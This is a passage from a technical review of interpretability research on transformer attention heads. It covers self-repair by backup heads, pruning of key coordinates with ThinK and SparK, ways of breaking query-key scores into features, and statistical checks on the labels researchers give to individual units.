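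The rest of the circuit had made up for most of the loss. Eight other heads raised their direct contribution to the margin from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and these backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. To test whether the backups caused the recovery, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while holding the eight heads at their outputs from the intact model, which lowered the margin by a further 0.57.

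A minimal example shows why removing one head at a time misses this arrangement. Suppose an early head writes 1 unit of some signal, and a later head writes 1 minus whatever the early head has written. In the intact model, the later head writes 0, so removing it leaves the total signal at 1. Removing only the early head also leaves the total at 1, because the later head then writes 1. Removing both heads reduces the total to 0.

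Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of each head in the intact model can fail to distinguish a backup like this from a head that does nothing. Their method removes the name movers first. For every other head u, it compares two effects:

growth of u = effect of removing u after the name movers are gone − effect of removing u from the intact model

Here an effect is the size of the change in the model's output probabilities. Each method's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen known backup head above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would score 0.5. Growth scored 0.94, while the effect of a single removal scored 0.60. Growth scored only 0.40 when other sets of three heads were removed that did similar damage, so it depends on which heads are missing and not just on how much damage their removal does.

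Evidence that the method works beyond this circuit is weaker. In 12 further tests, covering four kinds of head in GPT-2 Small, the average rank correlation between growth and measured repair was only 0.12. The method was also used to look for missing heads in circuits for repeating text in eight other models. The heads it identified outperformed random heads in all eight models, but the next-strongest induction heads in only five.

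Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether Pythia-1B compensates for the loss of a head, using a million tokens of ordinary text. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text, and compared the fall in the correct token's score with the head's direct contribution to that score. If a head directly contributes 1.0 and the score falls by only 0.6, the model has repaired 40% of the loss. The model partly repaired the loss of many heads in later layers at the tokens where those heads contributed most.

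Part of this can happen without any other head or neuron changing. The model rescales the residual stream to a standard length before it makes its predictions. If removing a head shortens the stream by 5%, the rescaling makes everything that remains about 5% larger. When Gong and colleagues fixed the rescaling at its original values, the GPT-2 backups kept about 80% of their growth, so rescaling explains little of it.

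### Backups that were working all along

Some compensation happens because removing heads also weakens the heads that counteracted them. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied GPT-2 heads that lower the score of a name the model is already about to predict. When the name mover heads are removed, these heads have less to suppress, so their negative contribution shrinks. Two of them accounted for 39% of the compensation. Other heads contributed little in the intact model but began to help after the removal, which looks more like a backup.

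Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that no switch is needed. The later head in the minimal example already works this way, since it follows the rule "1 minus the early head" before and after the removal. To test the idea, they varied an early unit's signal in steps instead of deleting it. Their models judged statements true or false. In each of four models, one or two feed-forward neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. The researchers set these neurons to a dose λ, where 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value for the opposite statement and 0 is the midpoint. They then measured the contribution E of later units to the right answer:

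E(λ) = own + γλ

If γ is negative, the later unit helps more as the early signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues call such a unit a counterweight. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well. In the GPT-2 name circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed such a line, and all seven were counterweights.

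This rule can also produce a head that seems dormant. At the normal dose, E is own + γ, which is zero when own equals −γ. The head then contributes nothing in the intact model but starts to help as soon as the early signal weakens. Gong and colleagues' results fit this fairly well, because their backups already contributed 0.57 before any removal and contributed more as more name movers were removed. But most of the units in the true–false test were neurons or other single directions, and the researchers chose them because their weights favour or suppress words about truth, so the 52 to 16 split between counterweights and other responsive units may not hold for heads in general.

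The dose also shows why the replacement value matters. Suppose an early neuron has the value 5 for a true statement and 3 for its false partner. Replacing 5 with the midpoint, 4, removes the difference between the statements and gives a dose of 0. Setting the neuron to 0 gives a dose of −4 and puts it far below its value for the false statement. A counterweight may react strongly to this extreme input, which would partly account for the apparent repair.

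The name movers are the main source of the right answer in the intact model, but removing them lowers the margin by only 11%. So even if removing a head does little harm, the head may not be idle. The length of its output can distinguish an idle head from one with a good backup, because the latter can still have a long output.

### Dropping key coordinates

Many query-key dimensions can also be removed. ThinK, a method by Xu and colleagues, is meant to remove the set of key coordinates whose loss changes a head's table of scores least. Checking every possible set would take too long, so ThinK scores each coordinate separately by the norm of its product matrix and drops those with small norms.

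Xu and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks, after another method had already reduced the stored text to 512 tokens. The average score was 40.46 with all key coordinates, 40.40 with 40% of them dropped, 40.52 with 50% dropped and 40.10 with 60% dropped. Ranking coordinates by the size of their keys alone was less reliable. In LLaMA-3-8B, dropping 40% of coordinates by that ranking lowered the average from 40.10 to 39.74.

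ThinK leaves the keys of the 32 most recent tokens intact. In a test with 2,048 stored tokens and 40% of the coordinates dropped, Mistral scored 42.27 with those keys intact and 40.76 when they were pruned too. So the coordinates that ThinK drops still contribute to the score at recent tokens.

### Why separate importances do not add up

When ThinK drops a set D of coordinates, the error in the unscaled scores is the sum of their product matrices. The squared size of that error is

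Σ_(i in D) ‖q[i]‖² ‖k[i]‖² + 2 Σ_(i<j, both in D) (q[i] · q[j]) (k[i] · k[j])

ThinK ranks the single-coordinate terms in the first sum. The cross terms in the second sum are the interaction terms of Tong and colleagues, one for each pair of dropped coordinates. *SPARK* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same expansion, but its printed version also counts pairs in which the model keeps one coordinate. Squaring the error gives only pairs in which the model drops both.

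A cross term is large when two coordinates rise and fall together in both the queries and the keys. The two-token example shows how much its size depends on the axes. In the original coordinates, the squared norms are 64 and 4, and the cross term is zero. After the 45-degree rotation, each dimension has a squared norm of 25, and the cross term is 18. The total is 68 in both cases because the scores are the same, but after the rotation the separate importances add up to only 50.

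Small correlations matter when a method drops many coordinates. Suppose it drops m coordinates whose product matrices all have norm N, and the average cosine similarity between two of these matrices is ρ. The squared error is then

m N² (1 + (m − 1) ρ)

Dropping 80% of 128 coordinates gives m = 102. The squared error is then about twice the sum of the single terms if ρ = 0.01 and about 11 times that sum if ρ = 0.1, because even weak correlations add up over 5,151 pairs.

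Liao and colleagues leave out the cross terms because they observed that different key coordinates are nearly uncorrelated. Under the formula, however, even weak correlations may produce cross terms too large to ignore. Tong and colleagues found substantial cross terms, though positive and negative ones can cancel.

In a model without RoPE, rotating a head's queries and keys to the principal axes of the keys makes k[i] · k[j] zero for every pair of different coordinates. The cross terms then vanish, and the squared norms add up exactly. But those axes depend on the text, so a coordinate's share of the total could change from one passage to the next. The rotations that RoPE permits cannot remove the cross terms between planes.

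### What SparK recovers

Unlike ThinK, SparK (Liao and colleagues) chooses separately for each token which coordinates to drop, and it replaces the dropped entries when it calculates attention. It stores the average importance of each token's dropped entries, then divides this by the size of the average query coordinate to get a replacement for each entry.

Liao and colleagues compared the methods on LongBench with LLaMA-3-8B, again keeping 512 tokens.

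| Key coordinates dropped | ThinK | SparK |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.46 | 40.46 |
| 50% | 36.09 | 40.22 |
| 80% | 17.36 | 39.40 |

SparK keeps 97% of the original score after dropping 80% of the coordinates. It fills the gaps with a typical magnitude for each token rather than recovering the original entries. Because importance measures size without sign, the formula always fills in a positive number, even where the original entry was negative.

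Part of the gain comes from choosing coordinates separately for each token. In a comparison at 80% without any filling, dropping the same coordinates for all tokens lowered performance by 55.7%, while choosing them for each token lowered it by 28.3%. In the head the researchers examined, a coordinate's contribution also varied so much between tokens that its standard deviation was larger than its mean.

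How many coordinates one can safely drop also depends on the set-up. On TREC, a question-classification task, Xu and colleagues dropped half the coordinates and LLaMA-3-8B's score fell only from 70.0 to 69.5. When Liao and colleagues ran ThinK on TREC with the same model and the same number of stored tokens, the score fell from 45.0 to 15.5. The different starting scores suggest that the two tests differed in more than the pruning.

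### Many coordinates, one signal

Correlated coordinates are a sign that the keys are low-rank, meaning that a few underlying numbers determine all the entries. In the extreme case, a single number s_b at each token b sets the whole key:

k_b = s_b u

where u is a fixed vector. If the 64 entries of u are equal, then every coordinate of the key is a copy of s_b. The query contributes only one number, q_a · u, to the scores. If its entries are also equal, removing one coordinate weakens every score by 1/64, or about 1.6%. All 64 coordinates are active and predictable, and each is almost harmless to remove, yet together they produce all of the head's attention.

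Real keys are less extreme, and it is not clear how low their rank is. Xu and colleagues measured attention weights after the softmax in LLaMA-2-7B and found that the 50 largest singular values held over 90% of the energy (the sum of the squared singular values). They take this as a sign that low-dimensional vectors could replace the keys, but they did not measure the keys themselves. Some low-rank structure also follows from the architecture, because the table of scores before the softmax has rank at most 128 in a head with 128 dimensions, however long the text is.

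Duplicate coordinates matter when researchers count units. If 64 coordinates follow one signal and that signal matches a brain network, all 64 will match it. They will also tend to get the same label if one looks at the tokens with the largest products. Neither result would be 64 separate pieces of evidence. (The opposite case, in which several features share the same dimensions, creates different problems.)

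One way to count signals instead of coordinates is to centre the table of scores, as in the centred norm, and take its singular values σ_1, σ_2 and so on. The number

(Σ σ_i²)² / Σ σ_i⁴

is 1 if a single signal produces all the differences in score, and r if r signals contribute equally. No change of basis affects it, because it depends only on the scores. In the two-token example it is 1. After the 45-degree rotation, both dimensions have a centred norm of 4.47 and both look busy, but their key entries are 1.41 above average at A and 1.41 below average at B. As far as attention is concerned, the two sets of keys are exact copies.

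## Features that spread over several dimensions

A feature is a property of the text that the model represents, such as "this token names a fruit". Many features seem to lie along a single direction in query-key space. A rotation can spread such a feature over two coordinates that carry the same signal, but the feature still lies along one direction. To find out why a head attends to a token, one can therefore look for directions and ignore the choice of coordinates.

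Let u be a direction, written as a vector of length 1. The unscaled score splits into a part along u and a remainder:

q · k = (q · u)(u · k) + q · (k − (u · k) u)

The first part uses one number from the query and one from the key, like the product in a single query-key dimension. A dimension is the special case where u has one entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere. A typical direction in a 64-dimensional head has nonzero entries at all 64 coordinates, so no single coordinate holds much of the feature. Some features need several directions, which span a subspace whose rank is the number of independent directions.

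### Superposition in query-key space

Superposition is the storing of more features than there are dimensions. The smallest example is a head with two dimensions and three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

u_1 = (1, 0),  u_2 = (−0.50, 0.87),  u_3 = (−0.50, −0.87)

Suppose a token with feature i has the key 3u_i, and a query that should match it is also 3u_i. The matching key then gets an unscaled score of 9, and the other two each get −4.5. After division by √2 and the softmax, the matching key has about 14,000 times the attention weight of either other key. The head can therefore distinguish three features in two dimensions.

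| Key, for the query 3u_2 | Product in dimension 1 | Product in dimension 2 | Unscaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | −4.5 | 0 | −4.5 |
| Feature 2 | 2.25 | 6.75 | 9 |
| Feature 3 | 2.25 | −6.75 | −4.5 |

Dimension 1 contributes to all three features, but for this query it does not distinguish the correct key from the key with feature 3. Its largest product, 9, comes from pairs in which both tokens have feature 1. A researcher who labelled the dimension by its largest products would name feature 1 and miss that the dimension also contributes to the other two features.

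Packed features interfere with each other when they occur on the same token. A token with features 1 and 2 has the key 3u_1 + 3u_2, and its score with the query for feature 1 is 4.5, half that of a token with feature 1 alone. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely appear on the same token.

### Contrastive covariance

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, propose a way to find the subspace of a chosen feature:

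1. Collect queries, each with a key that matches it on the feature and a key that does not.
2. Average the table q kᵀ over the matching pairs to get C⁺, and over the non-matching pairs to get C⁻.
3. Subtract to get ΔC = C⁺ − C⁻.
4. Take the singular value decomposition of ΔC.

The table q kᵀ has q[i] k[j] in row i and column j. Each diagonal entry is the product for one of the head's query-key dimensions, and these products add up to the unscaled score. The diagonal of ΔC therefore gives each dimension's average contribution to the gap in score between matching and non-matching pairs. The off-diagonal entries show how the coordinates combine into directions.

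The singular value decomposition splits ΔC into a sum of terms σ u vᵀ, ordered from the largest σ to the smallest, where u is a direction in query space and v is a direction in key space. Lee and colleagues take the feature's rank to be the number of terms, counted in that order, needed to reach 99% of the sum of the σ².

In the two-token example, let the feature be the token's identity, A or B. C⁺ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, C⁻ has −4 and 1, and their other entries are zero. The constant contribution of dimension 2 cancels out, so ΔC has an 8 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. It has rank 1, and its direction lies along dimension 1. After the 45-degree rotation, all four entries of ΔC are 4. The rank is still 1 and the singular value is still 8, but the direction is now (0.71, 0.71).

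The 99% count still depends slightly on the choice of axes. RoPE allows whole frequency planes to be rescaled, which changes the singular values and could move a weak direction across the threshold.

### A toy model with known features

To check the method, Lee and colleagues trained single attention heads on a task with features they had built into the data. A head receives 16 items and has to retrieve the label from one of them. Each item's vector combines two hidden variables, the label, and some noise. Each hidden variable is a random list of +1s and −1s. The vector that produces the query contains the same two variables as the target item, but different matrices embed them, so the head has to learn which directions correspond.

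Write z_1 and z_2 for the variables in the query, and z_1′ for the first variable in a non-matching key. Because the second variable is the same in the matching and the non-matching key, everything that involves it cancels:

ΔC = W_Q B_1 (E[z_1 z_1ᵀ] − E[z_1 z_1′ᵀ]) A_1ᵀ W_Kᵀ

Here E is an average over samples, and A_1 and B_1 are the matrices that embed the first variable in the items and in the query's input. If z_1 has r signs and z_1′ is equally likely to be any other combination of signs, the bracket equals the identity matrix times 2^r/(2^r − 1). ΔC then has rank r, as long as the head keeps all r signs distinct.

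As predicted, Lee and colleagues recovered both ranks from the trained heads as long as the sum of the ranks was no larger than the head's dimension. In a 16-dimensional head with variables of rank 3 and 5, the keys in the rank-3 variable's subspace clustered at the eight corners of a cube, one for each combination of three signs. The queries fell into the same clusters.

They then swapped two items' key coordinates within a subspace and left the rest of each key unchanged. Swapping within both variables' subspaces moved all the attention from the original item to the other one. Swapping within random subspaces of the same size moved much less attention, except when the two ranks added up to nearly the head's full dimension, since the swap then exchanged almost the whole key.

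When the ranks added up to more than the head's dimensions, parts of the two variables shared directions, and the method no longer recovered the correct ranks. The heads could still do the task, reaching 99% accuracy with 8 dimensions and up to 12 signs to match. In a second version of the task, which used continuous numbers instead of signs, 8-dimensional heads reached about 85%. One possible reason is that a head only has to tell signs apart, while continuous numbers require finer distinctions.

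Even with enough dimensions, the heads did not keep each variable together as one unit. In the continuous version, each number in the query interacted mainly with its counterpart in the key, so a variable that the researchers had defined as one rank-3 feature behaved more like three rank-1 features.

### Categories, order and words in Llama-3.1-8B

Lee and colleagues next applied the method to the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, whose heads have 128 query-key dimensions. They first studied heads that pick out the members of a category from a list. The prompts listed items such as fruits, animals and vehicles, then asked for one category. The query came from the last token and the keys from the listed items. ΔC had rank 1 for each of five categories.

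That result says less than it seems to. All the queries for ΔC_fruits come from prompts that ask for fruits. If queries and keys vary independently within each group of pairs, the average of q kᵀ is just the average query times the average key, so

ΔC = q̄ (k̄⁺ − k̄⁻)ᵀ

This has rank 1 for any category, however the head represents it. The direction v is the difference between the average fruit key and the average non-fruit key. The result therefore does not show that one dimension can hold the information about fruits that the head uses.

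The intervention is stronger evidence. Swapping two items' coordinates in the subspace spanned by the five category directions moved attention, for example from a fruit to an animal, and worked much better than the same swap in a random five-dimensional subspace. But it did not move all the attention, so these heads also respond to something outside the five directions.

The second study used prompts with nine statements such as "The jam is in Box Z", followed by a question about which box holds one of the objects. Earlier work had found that models can answer either by order, working out that the jam came second and retrieving the second box, or by the identity of the word "jam". Lee and colleagues built a separate contrast for each method and applied both to nine heads that often attend to the correct box.

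| Feature | Rank | Effect of swapping coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Category of an item | 1 for each category | Moves part of the attention |
| Order of a statement | Usually 2 or 3 | Moves part of the attention |
| Identity of the word | Usually 9 or 10 | Moves part of the attention |
| Order and identity together | – | Moves most of the attention |

The ranks are more informative here because each contrast covers many queries. With nine places in the list, averaging alone could give the order contrast a rank of up to 8, so a rank of 2 or 3 suggests that the head arranges the places compactly. The order subspace also worked in prompts about objects that the researchers had not used to find it. For word identity, the rank levelled off once the prompts contained enough different objects.

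Since the score is linear in the query, one can also calculate how much of it comes from each subspace:

q = q_order + q_word + q_rest

Multiplying each part of the query by the same key gives three numbers that add up to the score. Lee and colleagues removed the order part first, so anything the two subspaces share counts as order. In the prompt they show, word identity contributed more than order, though its subspace is also larger. A visible part of the scores came from q_rest, which neither feature explains. The split also revealed small errors that the softmax mostly hides, such as order contributing to the score for the wrong box.

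### Features chosen by the researcher

Contrastive covariance can only find features that someone has thought to look for. Lee and colleagues call their features "human-defined" and accept that these may not match the units in which the model represents things. The variables that split into separate numbers in their toy model are an example of this mismatch.

A second problem is that the subtraction keeps everything that differs between the two groups of pairs. The researchers could hold the other variable fixed in the toy model, but in ordinary language nobody can change whether a word names a fruit without changing other things about it. A direction that separates apples and pears from animals, vehicles, drinks and countries might represent fruit, or plants, or things people buy at a market. In a plot of 13 categories, keys for fruit, food and liquids lay near one another, which would fit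 a head that represents something broader than fruit.

Swapping coordinates cannot show which concept the direction represents, because the swap exchanges whatever the direction represents, regardless of what we call it. A better test would use items that fit some of the candidate concepts but not others, such as vegetables, which are plants but not fruit.

Still, choosing the feature in advance is useful because it commits the researcher to a prediction that can fail. The order subspace, for example, also worked on new objects, where it could have failed. With methods that don't need a chosen feature, researchers get the components first and label them afterward.

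### Singular vectors of the query-key matrix

The simplest of these methods needs only the head's weights. Without RoPE, the coordinate-free matrix G behind Bento's ρ is simply W_Qᵀ W_K. Its singular value decomposition splits the score into at most d terms:

x_a · G x_b = Σ_m (x_a · u_m) σ_m (v_m · x_b)

Each term pairs one direction in the query token's residual stream with one in the key token's. If the values σ_m all differ, these pairs are unique except for their signs. So every head has its own natural set of axes, but showing that they correspond to features requires a further argument.

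In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) trained a toy model with 20 features in a 10-dimensional residual stream. Without an attention head, the features formed ten pairs, each made up of two features pointing in opposite directions. They then added a head that had to attend whenever a particular feature x was in the query token and another feature y was in the key token. After training, G had a single large singular value, and its two singular vectors pointed along x and y.

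They also prove when this should happen. Let Σ_X be the sum of the matrices x_i x_iᵀ over all the features that can occur in the query token, and Σ_Y the same for the key token. For a head that has to detect one pair of features, the best G has rank 1, with

u ∝ Σ_X⁻¹ x  and  v ∝ Σ_Y⁻¹ y

If the features are spread evenly in all directions, Σ_X and Σ_Y are multiples of the identity and the alignment is exact. If many features crowd into some directions, the singular vectors tilt away from those directions. With the strongest crowding the researchers measured in GPT-2, the average cosine between features and singular vectors in the toy model was above 0.75. A cosine of 0.75 is an angle of about 41 degrees, so at that value the singular vector only roughly matches the feature's direction.

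When a head uses several features, they must also be at right angles to one another for singular vectors to match them, because singular vectors always are. In a toy model with 100 features, of which the head used 20 pairs, training pushed these features to right angles, and every pair matched its own singular vectors. But the researchers had given each pair a different importance. If two pairs were equally important, their singular values would be equal, and any rotation of the two pairs of singular vectors would be an equally valid decomposition. When the head had to use more features than it had dimensions, some features shared singular vectors, though most singular vectors still aligned with features.

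Nobody knows the true features of a real model in advance, but if a head attends to a token because of a few features, a few terms of the sum should account for the difference between that token's score and the average score of the others. Franco and colleagues tested this in heads of Pythia-160M that help complete sentences like the one about Mary and John, and found that one to four terms were typically enough. This count can be too low, because it stops as soon as the chosen terms reach the total. For example, terms of 5, 4, −4 and −3 add up to 2, so the count stops after the first term even though all four matter.

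A second measure of sparsity doesn't have this weakness. By that measure, contributions became more concentrated as Pythia trained. As a control, the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors while keeping the singular values, and the increase disappeared. The concentration therefore depends on the particular directions and doesn't follow from the head having a few large singular values. Some of the largest contributions came from terms with the smallest singular values, so ranking directions by singular value from the weights alone would miss them.

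#### From directions to causes of attention

*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) used these directions to trace which earlier parts of a model cause a head to attend where it does. Its method replaced the softmax with a linear approximation. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) improved the method by working with the actual attention weight. The new method, ACC++, splits a head's input by source and singular direction, then removes the most influential pieces one after another until the attention weight falls below a threshold. It also moves biases and RoPE rotations into the token vectors, so that one matrix per head is enough.

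Most of the signals that ACC++ identifies lie along a single singular direction. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small, ACC++ traced circuits with an average of 154 connections, compared with 639 for the older method. A language model then wrote a short description of each signal, and a separate test checked whether the description fitted the signal's strongest examples better than random text. It did for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models. The test is easy to pass, since even a vague description can succeed.

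In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) learned which directions GPT-2 Small needs for a task. They gave each singular direction a switch between 0 and 1, and trained the switches to keep the model's predictions the same while keeping as few directions as possible. On the Mary and John task, the reduced model kept about 9% of the directions and made the same prediction as the original 77% of the time. On a task that asks for a number larger than an earlier one, it kept about 5% of the directions but matched the original only 33% of the time. The switches also covered the value, output and feed-forward matrices, so these figures don't measure how many query-key directions each task needs.

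Lee and colleagues cite similar decompositions of query-key interactions in image models by Pan and colleagues (2024) and Doshi and colleagues (2026, *Bi-orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers*). This work finds separate channels for position and content.

### Pairs of dictionary features

Singular vectors give a head with 64 dimensions at most 64 pairs of directions, which is too few if the head uses features in superposition. A sparse autoencoder avoids that limit. It is a small network trained to rewrite each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers then name a direction by reading the texts in which it is active.

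Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, insert this sum on both sides of the score. If f_i(a) is the strength of feature i at token a, and d_i is its direction, then

x_a · G x_b = Σ_i Σ_j f_i(a) f_j(b) (d_i · G d_j) + terms with biases and errors

Each term pairs one feature at the query token with one at the key token. With 50 active features at each token there are 2,500 terms, but one can sort them by size and read the largest. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) had split scores in a similar way, with dictionaries for the queries and keys themselves.

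Kamath and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with a second "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The heads that retrieve the name combined two matches, one for names in general and one for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the feature "name of aunt or uncle" from the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped copying and predicted typical names for aunts instead. This required removing the feature in 3–10% of all heads. When the researchers froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many, which suggests that other heads compensate when their attention is not frozen.

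Another way to get this kind of evidence is to compress the queries and keys of a head whose job is already known. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* looked at heads in DeepMind's large model Chinchilla that attend to the letter of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question.

In that 2023 study, the researchers replaced the heads' queries and keys with low-rank versions, and the attention still had the same effect on the answer. A small subspace was therefore enough for this task. In Haiku, Kamath and colleagues also identified a feature that is active on correct answers and that such heads match.

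The sum explains an attention score, but not how the softmax weighs that score against the others. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the terms for every token, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that keep attention away from the tokens that receive little of it. The sum also leaves the error terms unexplained, since they contain whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, turn such pairs into rules for GPT-2 Small. One first-layer head has an output feature that becomes active at "then" if "If" came earlier, and a single pair of features explains most of this behavior. Other rules capture part of the competition between tokens. Suppose "speaks" attends to an earlier Canadian city, which promotes "English". This rule fails if the text also contains "Montreal",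 and "Montreal" attracts more attention and suppresses "English". Examples where the output feature is active would not reveal this, because the feature is inactive when "Montreal" is present. About 100 rules described most output features well, but the fit was worse in later layers.

### Retraining a model for sparse attention

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) change the model instead of decomposing it. They give each pair of tokens a binary gate that opens with probability 1/(1 + e^(−q·k)). A closed gate sets that pair's attention weight to zero after the softmax. Training reduces the expected number of open gates while holding the model's prediction loss at a chosen target.

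| Model | Loss before | Target loss | Token pairs still connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Each GPT-2 text had 64 tokens, which gives 2,080 pairs under a causal mask, so 0.22% is about five pairs per head. Part of this reduction probably comes from the loss of attention sinks, which an idle head no longer needs because it can close all its gates.

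The retrained models are easier to analyse. Explaining 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right answer on a copying task required 61 heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse version. But the explanation applies to the retrained model, which may solve the task differently from the original. The method also reduces only the number of token pairs. Each remaining score is still a sum over all of the head's query-key dimensions, and features can still share those dimensions.

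| Method | Starts from | Returns | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive covariance | Matching and non-matching pairs for a chosen feature | A subspace for queries and one for keys | Features nobody looked for |
| Singular vectors | The head's weights | At most d pairs of directions | Features not at right angles, or equally strong |
| Dictionary features | Residual-stream vectors and a trained dictionary | Named pairs of features | Reconstruction errors and most of the competition between tokens |
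| Sparse post-training | A model and text to retrain it on | A model with few connected token pairs | The structure inside each score |

### Heads with several functions

A whole attention head can also have more than one function. Ahmad and colleagues examined head 9.6 of GPT-2 Small (layer 9, head 6, counting from 0), one of the heads that copy the right name. One direction separated names (average value 3.52) from action words (average value −4.44). Another responded to names, often more strongly at their first mention. A third responded almost only to the first token of the text, much as one would expect of a direction involved in an attention sink. These interpretations rest on a few example sentences, and the researchers say they have not established what each direction causes.

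The same head can also do one job in response to different signals. Franco, Rohr and colleagues compared sentences in which the right answer is the first of two names with sentences in which it is the second. Head 9.9 copied the name in both, but it received very different signals. It relied on a signal marking "the second item in a parallel pair" when the answer came second, and on more general cues about repeated structure when it came first. A time course of the head's output length would look similar in the two cases.

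Kamath and colleagues found two matches operating in the same heads at once. Their text was about "Aunt Mary Sue" and broke off after a later "Aunt Mary". One match linked the later "Mary" to the token that had followed "Mary" before, and the other linked names of aunts and uncles. The two matches interacted little, so a single direction could not produce both.

Functions can also spread across heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for an attention layer, made of many features that each combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they tied each feature to one head, the substitute needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. They describe these results as preliminary. The comparison tests ways of describing the layer, so it is indirect evidence about how the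 model divides work among heads.

### When a single dimension could be the right unit

A single dimension is a suitable unit if a feature has rank 1 and its direction lies along one axis. The squared entries of u add up to 1, and the largest measures how closely u lies along one axis. In the two-token example, this value is 1 in the original coordinates and 0.5 after the 45-degree rotation. For a random direction in 64 dimensions, it is about 0.1. The value has to be high for both the query and key directions, because a feature that lies along one axis in the keys could still use many coordinates of the query.

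The dimension must also be free of other features. In the example with three features in two dimensions, u_1 lies exactly along dimension 1, but dimension 1 also affects the scores for the other two features.

BERT's separator head may come close to meeting the first condition, but even it uses a small group of coordinates rather than one. In a model with RoPE, the natural version of the test adds the squared entries of the two coordinates in each frequency plane. If one plane held nearly all of a category direction in Llama, and no other feature used that plane, it would be reasonable to track it through a text as a unit.

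## Testing a claim about what a unit means

After choosing a dimension to track, researchers usually work out what it responds to by looking at the tokens where its values are largest. For example, noun queries with pronoun keys were among the six most common combinations in the largest products of L8H2D51, the BERT dimension that best matched a brain network in "Pie man". From this, one could claim that the dimension responds to noun–pronoun pairs.

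The claim needs rewording before anyone can test it. A dimension's product is a query entry times a key entry, so a dimension cannot single out particular pairs. If nouns and verbs have large positive query entries, and pronouns and punctuation marks have large positive key entries, all four combinations have large products. Liu and colleagues' figures for L8H2D51 fit this pattern, with all four combinations among its top six. Verbs made up 20.27% of the queries and punctuation 21.53% of the keys, so the name "noun–pronoun" leaves out much of what the dimension responds to. A testable version is that the dimension has unusually large query entries at nouns and unusually large key entries of the same sign at pronouns.

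### Base rates

A label's share of the top pairs means little unless it is divided by the label's share of all pairs in the text. If the nouns among L8H2D51's top queries (30.20%) and the pronouns among its top keys (23.07%) combined at random, about 7% of the top pairs would be noun–pronoun. In a text where 20% of the tokens are nouns and 10% are pronouns, 2% of all pairs are noun–pronoun, so the ratio would be 7% to 2%, or 3.5. A ratio near 1 would mean that the label describes the text rather than the dimension. Liu and colleagues report no base rates.

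A high ratio can still arise by chance, because a few repeated words can supply most of the top pairs. To check this, one can shuffle the part-of-speech tags among the text's distinct words, pick the best label again, and compute its ratio. Shuffling by distinct word ensures that all occurrences of a name get the same tag. Picking a new label each time accounts for the original label having been chosen over 288 others. If shuffled tags often give a ratio as high as the real one, the label fails the test.

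People also see patterns in random material. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. The annotators did not know whether a set contained the sentences with the highest values for a unit or a random selection. At least one annotator found a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets, and both did in 4 of them.

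A label can also be too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests scoring methods by taking a label that fits a neuron perfectly and adding it to random inputs until only half of the labelled inputs activate the neuron. A good scoring method should give the broadened label a lower score. The paper also runs the opposite test, removing the label from inputs it correctly describes. Most scoring methods failed at least one of the two tests.

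The share of top pairs with the label would fail the first test, because every top pair would still have the label after the number of labelled inputs doubled. The ratio of that share to the base rate would pass, because it would halve. But if half the labels were removed at random instead, the ratio would fail, because the share and the base rate would both halve and leave it unchanged. The share would pass that test, so a researcher should report both numbers.

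### New text

Bolukbasi and colleagues' main finding was that a unit's apparent meaning can change with the text. Their units were coordinates of BERT's last-layer output vector at the marker that opens each input. They called these coordinates neurons, but the coordinates are neither feed-forward neurons nor query-key dimensions.

The sentences with the highest values for neuron 221 had a clear theme in each dataset. Those from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described a historical event. Those from novels described characters taking objects out of pockets, coats or briefcases. Someone who had seen only one dataset could have confidently given the neuron a misleading label. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

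Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each dataset occupies its own region of the vector space, and nearby sentences tend to be similar. The top sentences for any direction come from one edge of the dataset's region, so they can share a topic that the neuron does not encode.

Some patterns did hold across datasets. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's value and checked whether a given word became steadily more common or steadily less common from one group to the next. Within a single dataset, 23–30% of neuron–word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed one in all four datasets. This is far more than expected by chance, but most of the trends in any one dataset did not hold in all four.

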